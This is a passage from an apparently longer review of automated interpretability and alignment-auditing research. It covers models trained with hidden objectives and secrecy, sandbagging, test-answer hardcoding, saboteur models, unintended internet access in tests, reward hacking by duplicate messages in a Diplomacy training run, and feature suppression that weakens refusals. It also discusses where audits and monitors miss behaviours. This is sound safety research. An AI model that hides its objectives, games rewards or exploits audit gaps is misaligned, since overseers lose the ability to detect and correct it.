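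SAIA did worse on detectors that relied on unusual attributes, such as a tie detector that responded more strongly to ties worn by women. Li and colleagues think this is because the agent's language model has its own biases. The image generator was also biased and nearly always drew a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie, so an agent that didn't specify a woman would rarely have tested one.

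The team then applied SAIA to two widely used models. They reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories, and that YOLOv8, an object detector they tested for use in self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. They checked these findings on real photographs with and without the classroom, laboratory or crosswalk.

| Model and object | Generated pictures: with / without | Real photographs: with / without |
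|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The pedestrian result looks alarming because a car must also detect people who cross elsewhere, but photographs with and without crosswalks may differ in other ways, such as how large or clear the people are. Adding crosswalks to the same photographs would be a stronger test. The teacher result is less worrying because the difference on real photographs is small, and a classroom is a reasonable clue that someone is a teacher.

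### Searching for features in Gemma-2

A single layer of a language model can have thousands of features, and a researcher may not know which to examine. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a system that searches for relevant features and then explains them. They tested it mainly on features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google.

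A user asks for features related to Spanish, for example. The search works as follows:

1. The system collects prompts in several labelled groups, such as Spanish prompts and prompts in other languages, and records how strongly each feature responds to each prompt.
2. It compresses these records to a few dimensions and links each prompt to its nearest neighbours. An algorithm then looks for groups of closely linked prompts, much as spectral relevance analysis groups heatmaps.
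3. It tests whether each feature is more active in one group than in the others, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and drops features with small differences.
4. A language model screens the remaining candidates and keeps only 0.2–4.0% of them.

The surviving features responded more strongly to the intended kind of text than to random text for all five language families tested, and for computer code, mathematics and harmful requests. This shows the search can find features for a category someone has named. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that the method needs prompts with group labels, and leave fully unsupervised discovery to future work.

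A second agent then explains each feature. It writes texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that should not, measures the activations, and revises its hypothesis up to four times. One feature's original label was about technology and troubleshooting, and the revised label added that the text had to be in informal French.

To test whether revision helps, the researchers ranked the original label and its revisions on seven measures and counted how often a revision came first. This happened for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's language model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They conclude that revision consistently improves the labels, but they compared each original with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. Gemini and Claude are very close to that rate, and GPT-4o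 mini is below it. The French example shows that revision can help, but these results don't show that it usually does.

The system can also intervene inside the model. The researchers asked it for a feature related to explosives, and it found one that responded to hazardous prompts. When the system strongly suppressed this feature in a version of Gemma-2 trained to follow instructions, the model became less likely to refuse a hazardous request. It still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless ones normally. This experiment provides causal evidence, which clustering activations cannot, but it used only a few prompts.

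Other researchers have also applied agents to sparse autoencoders. *SAGE* (2026) describes an agent that proposes several explanations for a sparse autoencoder feature and tests them against the feature's activations. It reports that the resulting explanations are more accurate than those from earlier methods. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do interpretability research with sparse autoencoders on their own.

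### How far this counts as discovery

In most of these experiments, a person chose what the agent should examine. MAIA received one neuron or one class at a time, and *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses MAIA to label one visual concept per run. Later agents instead audit a whole language model.

Li and colleagues supplied many of SAIA's ideas in its instructions. They told it to consider context, demographics, lighting and similar properties, and gave "surfboards in a beach setting" as a sample answer. Beaches were one of the settings in their benchmark. SAIA still had to work out which attribute affected each detector, but it did not have to come up with the setting as a possible cause.

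Without such hints, an agent tests the plausible hypotheses its language model generates. With the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag, an agent might notice the tag if it appeared in several of the highest-scoring photographs. Otherwise it would probably test saddles, riders and meadows, because it would have little reason to draw a horse with a copyright tag in the corner. Clustering heatmaps does not require this guess, because the tagged pictures form a group even if nobody has thought of tags.

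An agent can test whether a cue affects a model's output. Heatmaps highlighting the watermark on garbage trucks formed a neat cluster, but the watermark had little effect on the classifier when researchers pasted it into other pictures. An agent could run that test itself, provided its editing tool changed only the watermark. It would therefore make sense to use clustering to propose candidates and an agent to test them. The FIND results offer some support for this, since giving GPT-4 relevant examples raised its success on concepts from 56% to 89%.

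A wide search would be fairly cheap. Ten rounds of SAIA cost about $3 and take 100 to 200 minutes on one graphics card, and most runs stop after two to four rounds. Examining all 1,000 ImageNet classes would cost at most about $3,000, without anyone first having to pick out suspicious ones. But the search would produce up to 1,000 reports of bias, and nobody has measured what share of them would be false. All the detectors in Li and colleagues' benchmark had a planted reliance, so it could not measure how often SAIA reports a bias in a model that has none.

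## Anthropic's auditing agents: searching language models for planted behaviours

MAIA and SAIA examined one neuron or one class at a time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents that examine a whole language model. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its audits of new models had been taking up a lot of researchers' time. Each agent has a different job:

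- The investigator can chat with the model under study (the target), search its training data and use interpretability tools, which show what is active inside the network. It knows that something is wrong with the target but not what.
- The evaluation agent receives a researcher's description of one behaviour and builds a test of how often a model shows it.
- The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations with the target in parallel and looks for anything concerning.

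The evaluation agent therefore measures behaviours that somebody has already named, while the other two search for unknown ones.

### The hidden objective

Anthropic tested the investigator on a model whose hidden objective was already known. Researchers had taught this model about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to hide its objective. The finished model did whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things its training had never rewarded. To succeed, an auditor had to uncover this objective, not just the odd habits that followed from it. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of four human teams had already done so.

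The investigator agent won the game in 13% of its runs under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Interpretability tools and a tool that searched the training data by meaning were key to winning. Anthropic had used this same game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar target.

Boyer (2025) reports in reading-group notes that a run takes three to eight hours and that there were 53 planted habits. Anthropic has published the transcript of one 781-turn run. At turn 30, the agent attributed the model's behaviour to a commercial bias. By turn 132, it had found fictional research in the training data and attributed the behaviour to that, which was close to the truth. By turn 779, it was 95% confident that the model had learned from coordinated fabrications across many fields.

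Its final report lists 139 behaviours. If the researchers planted 53, at least 86 entries (62%) either repeat another entry or describe something nobody planted. For example, the promotion of bottled water appears twice, and another entry is a preference for long answers, which many chatbots share. The list includes planted behaviours, such as adding chocolate to savoury recipes, but a reviewer would have to test every entry to identify them.

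### Pooling many runs

Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and gave their findings to another agent, which raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. According to Boyer, this outer agent started with ten randomly chosen reports. The reason for the improvement is simple:

1. A single run misses the objective with a probability of 0.87.
2. The runs start from the same state, make different random choices and don't see one another's work. The chance that all ten miss is therefore 0.87 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.25.
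3. At least one of the ten reports contains the right answer about 75% of the time.

The outer agent won less often than that, probably because it also had to recognise the right answer. On average, only 1.3 of every ten such reports give the right answer.

Pooling also collects false leads. Suppose there are 100 possible false leads and each appears in 2% of runs, so an average run produces two. The table compares keeping every finding from ten runs with keeping only those that appear in at least two of the runs.

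| Findings kept | Chance that the true objective is among them | Average number of false leads |
|---|---|---|
| All findings from one run | 13% | 2 |
| All findings from ten runs | 75% | 18 |
| Findings that at least two of ten runs report | 38% | 1.6 |

Requiring runs to agree removes most of the false leads, but it also loses about 60% of the gain in discovery. It works only if different runs make different mistakes. Copies of the same language model tend to start with the same hypotheses, and a false lead that most of them produce will still be accepted. Pooling also can't reveal a behaviour that no run would ever elicit.

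### Ten planted behaviours

For the other two agents, Anthropic planted one of ten behaviours at a time. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* adds that Anthropic planted them through the target's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, and ran the evaluation agent five times per behaviour. A run succeeded if the agent's test distinguished the model with the behaviour from one without it, which happened in 44 of 50 runs (88%).

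The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, including self-promotion, deliberately poor work on research tasks, and writing code that merely returns the answers a test expects. Boyer also lists weaknesses in the agent's designs, such as small samples and unrealistic prompts. The standard for success was fairly loose, because a test that measured a generally agreeable tone might distinguish a flattering model from an ordinary one without measuring flattery itself.

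The red-teaming agent found seven of the ten behaviours. Each conversation began with a seed instruction, a short idea for what to try. Boyer reports that the agent used each of 255 seeds twice, and that a filter then kept the 60 most concerning conversations. A person still had to read those 60, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent's breadth creates this work.

Seven out of ten is a rough estimate of a discovery rate. Even if the ten were a random sample of similar behaviours, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The agent also sometimes used the target's system prompt to uncover the behaviour, and it would not have that help with a behaviour learned in training.

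Anthropic later released tools for both jobs. Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly, and Bloom builds evaluations for a named behaviour.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained behaviours into the AuditBench models instead of writing them into a prompt. They used either conversations that demonstrated a behaviour or 40,000 fictional documents that described it. Many models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to, using a weaker and a stronger method. They report that before this training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9%. After the stronger method, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

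The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one other tool. A run succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues a text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
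| Prefilling: the investigator writes the start of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Conversations that Petri had already held | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: a change to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the text completion, user sampling and prefilling rows, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. Without the helper, these tools did no better than chat alone. The investigator didn't use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it prefilled replies, it often used words the target would probably have produced anyway.

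The discovery rate also depended heavily on how the team had trained the target. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger secrecy training. For the second group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points. It is unclear which kind of training best resembles how a flaw would arise by accident, so neither figure is a reliable forecast of the discovery rate for a real model.

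AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because wrong guesses are not penalised. A run can succeed with one right guess and nine wrong ones. Some guesses marked wrong may also be right, since the team did not remove the oddities that the original model already had.

The researchers looked at where false leads come from. Honesty steering often made targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up on these admissions. Runs that read Petri's conversations questioned the target only about a third as often as runs with chat alone. Half of the runs that read Petri's conversations used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the other runs almost never raised.

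### Better questions or a look inside

One AuditBench behaviour was scepticism about proposed laws on AI. In a model trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see which sparse autoencoder features were active inside the target. These included features for AI governance and regulation, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy.

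This may be weaker evidence for interpretability tools than it looks, because prefilling and text completion, each with the helper model, found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs without using the target's internals. Much of the gain from the internal features may therefore have come from a hint about what to ask.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder. If questioning a model can already reveal a behaviour, an apparent gain from internal tools may only reflect better questioning. They express the limit as a formula. Let $D$ be the questions and answers an auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation of itself, $W$ the output of an internal tool, $X$ a new question and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $G$ is the amount by which the tool raises the best accuracy anyone could reach in predicting $Y$, then

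$$0\le G\le\sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}{2}}.$$

The term $I$ is the information that the tool adds about the answer beyond everything else the auditor has. If a model explains itself fully and truthfully, the tool adds nothing and the best possible gain is zero. But the formula applies to a perfect reasoner, and a real auditor may still benefit from a tool that repeats something the auditor has overlooked.

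The team separated the two effects by controlling what the models disclosed. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about a car, such as its colour, price and horsepower, and decides whether to buy it based on only one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule. Another third learned to explain a false rule based on entirely different facts, though their answers still followed the true one. The rest learned no explanation.

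An auditing agent received ten questions with the model's answers and, in most conditions, the output of one tool. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 used the rule to predict the model's answers to 90 new questions. The table shows how often the predictions matched the actual answers.

| Evidence in addition to the ten answers | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
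|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, only gradient attribution and relevance patching helped. Both score each fact by how strongly it affects the answer. Their advantage was larger when the agent had less other evidence. When the agent had three answers instead of ten and no true explanations, relevance patching added about 10 percentage points.

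Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. For relevance patching, more than half of the variation in the scores depended on whether a fact was part of the rule. For the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, almost half depended on which fact was being scored, and only about 2% on whether the model used it. Such a tool can show that the model represents the car's colour without showing that colour affects the decision.

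A simple program with no access to the model's internals came close to the best internal tools. It searched for decision rules that fitted the same ten answers and took a majority vote among them, reaching 77.1% with no explanation trained and 78.5% with false explanations. The program had the advantage of knowing what form the rules took. Still, its success shows that GPT-5.1 had not used all the information in the answers, so part of the gain from the internal tools may have come from making up for its imperfect reasoning.

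The team argues that methods which fail on such simple rules are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is plausible for the logit lens but less certain for sparse autoencoders, because those tested came from an existing collection for Gemma 2 and may have lacked features for rules the models learned later. The researchers also let an AI agent try to improve the auditor. It tested 78 variants in about 25 hours and raised accuracy by only one or two points over relevance patching.

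### What an agent thinks to ask

The methods for classifiers take their inputs from a dataset, whereas auditing agents write their own and so can test situations that appear in no dataset. But the agents find only the behaviours that those inputs bring out.

For example, some AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An investigator that could only chat with the target model rarely identified this behaviour, because it saw nothing unusual unless it claimed to work there. User sampling, which makes the target write the user's side of a conversation, helped because the target wrote users who said they were Anthropic researchers. The investigator then made the same claim and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker secrecy training.

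Petri's coverage depends on its seed instructions, and the standard set consists mostly of opportunities for serious sabotage. An investigator with Petri's conversations identified excessive agreement with users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it identified an unusual concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. People also choose the starting points for the audits Anthropic runs before releasing a model. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of that procedure, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, within which an investigator model can improvise.

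### Finds that nobody planted

Anthropic also used the agents on real models. The red-teaming agent found what the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state in Claude Opus 4. When two copies of the model talk to each other for long enough, they very often begin to express spiritual bliss. Nobody had deliberately trained the model to do this, so finding it is better evidence of discovery than finding a planted behaviour, though it can't contribute to a discovery rate. Boyer reports that the investigator found that real models could produce harmful content, but that it missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail.

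Later audits report how often models misbehave. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated runs of its Gemini models across 17 scenarios designed to tempt them into sabotage. It attributes many of these cases to the models being overeager in playing a role or pursuing a goal. Such a figure does not measure what share of the models' faults the audit found.

Other searches start from transcripts of ordinary work or testing. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a published report on the model's tests, mentions a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Monitoring found no deliberate underperformance or attempts to evade oversight.

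After four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned a very large set of transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew about them and was searching for a known kind of problem.

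A summary can leave out important evidence that the transcripts contain. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. An automated auditor then tested the three saboteurs and two harmless models, generating about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

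A human auditor who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to read the reports and a selection of transcripts. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. However, two harmless models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate of such an audit.

The automated auditor almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. All five models showed a good deal of erratic misbehaviour, so the averages hid the few clear cases, much as class averages had hidden the aeroplane classifier's use of padding. Treutlein and colleagues note that the sabotaging models' scores would have stood out against those of a normal production model. The human auditor found many of the incriminating examples by opening the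 transcripts that scored highest for bizarre behaviour.

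## Comparing model outputs with sparse autoencoder features

Researchers can tag every text using the same long list of concepts and count the tags, instead of summarising thousands of transcripts. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) take the list from a sparse autoencoder, so nobody has to decide in advance which concepts might matter. They use the autoencoder's features to annotate text from any source, whereas agents like Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's search such features to learn about the model that contains them.

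### How a sparse autoencoder produces named features

A single activation in a language model rarely has a clear meaning, because models seem to represent more concepts than a layer has activations. A sparse autoencoder gets around this by rewriting each token's activations as a few features from a large dictionary. For a token's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, it computes

$$\mathbf{a}=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

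The vector $\mathbf{a}$ has one entry per feature, and after training most entries are zero for any given token. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant. In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i,$$

where the second term penalises activity and $\lambda$ sets how heavily.

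Suppose an activation is (3, 2) and the dictionary has features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). An exact reconstruction needs both features, with strengths 3 and 2, and incurs a sparsity penalty of 5λ. A third feature in the direction of (3, 2) can reconstruct the activation alone with a strength of about 3.6, which reduces the penalty to about 3.6λ. If that combination is common in the training text, the dictionary will tend to include a feature for it.

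The features start out unlabeled. To label one, a language model reads ten passages that activate the feature and ten that don't, then writes a phrase such as "mentions of dogs". Jiang and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 features for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and found existing labels for 61,521 of them. Llama only reads the texts, which can come from any model, including one that outsiders can use only through an API.

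### A comparison with three features

The method represents a document by each feature's highest activation on any token. For example, if a feature for requests for clarification has activations of 0, 0, 2.1, 0.4 and 3.0 on the five tokens of the answer "Sure! Which carton?", the document's value for that feature is 3.0. The table applies this to four answers from each of two models.

| Answer | Asks for clarification | Uses a table | Polite opening |
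|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Model A, 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A, 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Model A, 4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Model B, 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Model B, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, 3 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Model B, 4 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

A feature counts as present in an answer if its value is above zero. Model A asks for clarification in 75% of its answers and Model B in 25%, a difference of 50 percentage points. Tables are 50 points more frequent in Model B's answers, and polite openings are equally common in both. With more than two models, the method takes each model's frequency and subtracts the highest frequency among the others. If a Model C asked for clarification in 60% of its answers, Model A's lead would shrink to 15 points.

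On real data, Jiang and colleagues relabelled the 200 features with the largest differences in frequency and had a language model merge them into at most ten hypotheses. Another language model then judged whether each response had each hypothesised property. This check matters because a feature's label can be misleading even when the difference in frequency is real.

### Differences between models

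The team first tested the method on known differences, using film descriptions from different genres and chatbot answers rewritten in 13 tones. GPT-5 scored how closely the top five features matched the true difference, from 0 to 1. The features averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. Asking GPT-5 to name the main difference after reading both sets of texts scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones, so the features had no clear advantage on these easy cases.

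The team then compared Grok-4, a model from xAI, with nine other frontier models of 2025 on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 was the most likely to clarify ambiguities by asking for more context or detail. The share of its answers that did so was 46 percentage points higher than for GPT-5, which came second. In another comparison, LLaVA-Next, a version of the older Vicuna model adapted to handle images, sometimes inserted irrelevant remarks about "everybody" or "nobody" into its answers.

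Two baselines used a language model to list the differences between responses to the same prompt, then either summarised or clustered the lists. The clustering baseline also found that Grok-4 tended to end by inviting further interaction or clarification, again leading GPT-5 by 46 points, so the best-known finding did not require a sparse autoencoder. On average, though, the feature method's hypotheses described larger differences, and a larger share of them passed the check in comparisons among many models.

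It was also cheaper. These are the numbers of tokens each method processed to generate its hypotheses:

| Comparison | Features | Baseline: summaries | Baseline: clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| One model with and without a system prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

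The saving is largest in the first row because the reader processes each response once and can reuse the result, while the baselines have to reread the responses for every new comparison.

The researchers also compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, to find features that became more frequent with each generation. Answers increasingly acknowledged trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onwards the models began to offer personalised follow-ups. Newer models were also more likely to treat objects as people, but only when asked to play a character. GPT-5 did so on almost all of 185 new role-play prompts.

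### Correlations, clusters and searches

The same tags can show which concepts occur together unexpectedly. Jiang and colleagues measured this with normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)},$$

which is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that only ever occur together. If 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 20 contain emojis and all the Croatian ones are among those 20, the value is log 50 / log 100, or 0.85. The method keeps pairs with a high value but dissimilar labels, since nobody needs to learn that "dog" goes with "pet".

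The researchers hid 10 texts with an artificial correlation, such as Croatian with emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The feature method listed relevant pairs each time, while a language model that read the same texts in ten different orders only sometimes found the correlations. However, the researchers picked out the relevant pairs using keywords they already knew, so the test doesn't show that a reviewer would have noticed them. The 61,521 features form about 1.9 billion possible pairs. On real internet comments, the method found offensive language alongside mentions of race, gender and religion.

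Users can also use feature labels to cluster texts by a chosen property. When the team kept only features related to step-by-step reasoning, solutions to school mathematics problems were grouped by how the writer explained them, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". Ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or travel times. The feature clusters were less distinct. A language model given only the cluster descriptions put 55–75% of solutions back in their original feature cluster, compared with 42–98% for the embedding clusters.

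The team tested search on six collections of 10,000 texts, using queries about properties rather than topics. The features generally matched or beat the other search methods. The query "model stuck in repetitive loop" shows why. Ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the features returned a text that repeated itself. The features worked best on chat responses and similar texts, which resemble the data used to train this dictionary.

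### The phrase that Tulu-3 learned

The most convincing case of a discovered strategy concerns Tulu-3, an open language model with public training data. Jiang and colleagues looked for correlations between prompts and responses in 10,000 of its training examples. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts correlated with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The correlation came from the stock phrase "I hope it is correct", which the instructions for generating the data had specified. The language model baseline did not find this correlation.

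The team tested whether the model had learned the correlation in its training data by writing new prompts that varied five properties separately. Tulu-3 produced the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and a named character. It also used the phrase on some programming questions with those properties, although the phrase appeared in mathematics answers in the training data. A comparable Llama model never used it. The phrase is harmless, but the same procedure could reveal a harmful behavior that depends on an irrelevant cue.

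### A stronger baseline

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, question whether the features are worth the trouble. They improved the baseline that clusters a language model's lists of differences, then compared it with an adapted version of the feature method on 1,000 real user prompts. On 500 further prompts, they measured a hypothesis's frequency $f$, the share of cases where it applies, and its accuracy, the share of those cases where it points to the right model. Jiang and colleagues' score corresponds roughly to

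$$f\times(2\times\text{accuracy}-1).$$

A habit scores 0.1 if it appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model, or if it appears in every case but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. The two methods did about equally well on frequency and accuracy. The baseline usually had more of its hypotheses confirmed on the original data, and it described behaviour more broadly. For a new version of one Gemini model, the baseline reported that the model "uses tables", while the feature method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9% of responses.

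These results are compatible with the earlier ones because Kempf and colleagues compared only pairs of models, and Jiang and colleagues had also found a smaller advantage for features in pairwise comparisons. Features remain attractive for repeated comparisons among many models.

A small Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496 after training on risky financial advice, and only the baseline reported this difference. Differences in length can also distort the sparse autoencoder comparison, because it keeps each feature's strongest activation in an answer, and longer answers give every feature more chances to activate. A feature that fires at random on 0.1% of tokens would appear in about 7% of 68-token answers and 39% of 496-token answers, a difference of 32 points due to length alone.

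### Diplomacy

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu et al., 2026) applied the approach to the training of an agent. The team trained a large Qwen model by trial and error to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory while negotiating with, and often betraying, one another. The model was rewarded mainly for gaining territory. Two training runs produced 114 GB of trajectories, but only one run improved the model's play.

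The team ran the text the agent wrote through a Gemma model in windows of 1,024 tokens and used a sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features to identify which features were active. They then looked for features whose activity rose or fell over training. Single features were often uninformative, so they used a language model to merge those with similar explanations into "meta-features". A separate system summarised each game, then each batch of games, and prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to describe how the agent's behaviour had changed.

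The features revealed fine-grained habits. During training, the agent increasingly adopted the persona of Napoleon, including royal titles. Other features marked ultimatums, switches between languages and mid-sentence corrections. The summariser missed most of these but detected alliances against Germany, invalid orders, and confusion caused by mismatches between the game's phase and its recorded state. A strategy that unfolds over a game of about 50,000 tokens is hard to recognise in a 1,024-token window, and a summary can easily omit verbal habits.

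One feature revealed that the agent had learned to exploit a reward of 0.02 per message, given during certain phases, by sending duplicates. While checking this, the researchers noticed that it had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Simple text searches confirmed both trends. Another feature, for the command that ends a phase, separated the successful run from the failed one at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged. Counting uses of that command would probably have given the same warning, but only if someone had thought to count them.

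### Whether the Diplomacy findings helped people

Three developers of the training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They considered 90% of the hypotheses from the summariser worth exploring, compared with 85% of those from meta-features and 63% of those from single features.

An automated test gave the opposite order. A language model guessed which of two excerpts came from early in training and which from late, with and without a hypothesis as a hint. Yan and colleagues report that 90% of meta-features helped significantly, against 45% of single features and 21% of the summariser's hypotheses. But the test is biased towards features, because the researchers chose one excerpt from places where the feature was active. Suppose Napoleonic language appears in 10% of excerpts at both stages, so its frequency doesn't change with training. If the late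 excerpt always contains it and the early one is random, a model that follows the hint will still be right 95% of the time.

In a second study, 32 people tried the same task and gave 277 responses about 18 hypotheses. Accuracy rose with hints from 7 of the 12 meta-features and 1 of the 6 summariser hypotheses. If the hints had no effect, accuracy would still rise by chance for about half of them, so 7 of 12 is weak evidence. Results for individual hypotheses ranged from a gain of 52 points to a loss of 28, with only about 15 responses for each. Some excerpts did not contain the behaviour described in the hint.

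The team also added ten meta-features to the instructions of an untrained model, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, or 14.2%. The paper describes ten games per condition and reports a p-value of 0.006, but that p-value is consistent with 20 games per condition. With ten, the same averages and spreads give a p-value slightly above 0.05. The meta-features may well improve play, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

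### Wrong labels and missing concepts

A label based on twenty passages can be too narrow, too broad or wrong. A language model judge later tests the label rather than the feature, which removes false findings but can also discard a real difference that was badly described. Counts can be wrong even when labels are right. One cause is called feature absorption, where a general feature doesn't activate on some relevant text because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for animals might not activate on "dog", so a comparison would undercount animals.

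Relabelling features can't recover a concept that the dictionary lacks. Jiang and colleagues' dictionary comes from chat conversations, so it may have few features for a software agent's commands. About 4,000 of its features also have no labels, which the researchers think may be because Goodfire, the company that made the dictionary, removed many harmful features. Harmful features are among those a safety auditor would most want to count. Domino's list of phrases has the same limitation, but the dictionary is so long that its gaps are harder to notice.

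### Describing the text or the computation

The main objection is that Llama's features show how Llama represents a text, not how another model produced it. If two models gave identical answers to every prompt, the method would not distinguish them, even if one solved the problems and the other had memorised the answers.

A model can also have a hidden tendency that does not appear in its outputs. Kempf and colleagues tested a Gemma model that another team had trained to assume its user was a woman. Neither the features nor the baseline revealed this assumption, because the model never made it explicit in its responses to their prompts. The model's own activations might have revealed it.

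The Tulu-3 case shows that researchers can use text alone to establish what triggers a behaviour if they include the prompts and then vary them. The text cannot show which internal steps connect the trigger to the phrase.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They averaged the activations over each sentence of reasoning and trained sparse autoencoders with only 5 to 50 features, which sorted the sentences into kinds of reasoning step. Quality levelled off at around 10 to 20 categories. For one model, 14 of 15 categories matched a label written by a person, and retraining from different random starting points reproduced 93% of the features on average. A set of features this small gives a stable overview, but a rare strategy would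 probably be grouped into a larger category and missed.

They also tested whether the categories affected behaviour. For each category, they learned a change to the activations of the base model, the version before reasoning training, and applied it where the thinking model's activations indicated that category. This closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base model and thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for thinking models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. They optimised the changes to reproduce the thinking model's next words, so the result supports the categories as a group but doesn't prove that each label is right.

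A crosscoder compares the internals of two models directly. It is a sparse autoencoder with one shared list of features that must reconstruct both models' activations. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an informal report from Anthropic, use the training objective

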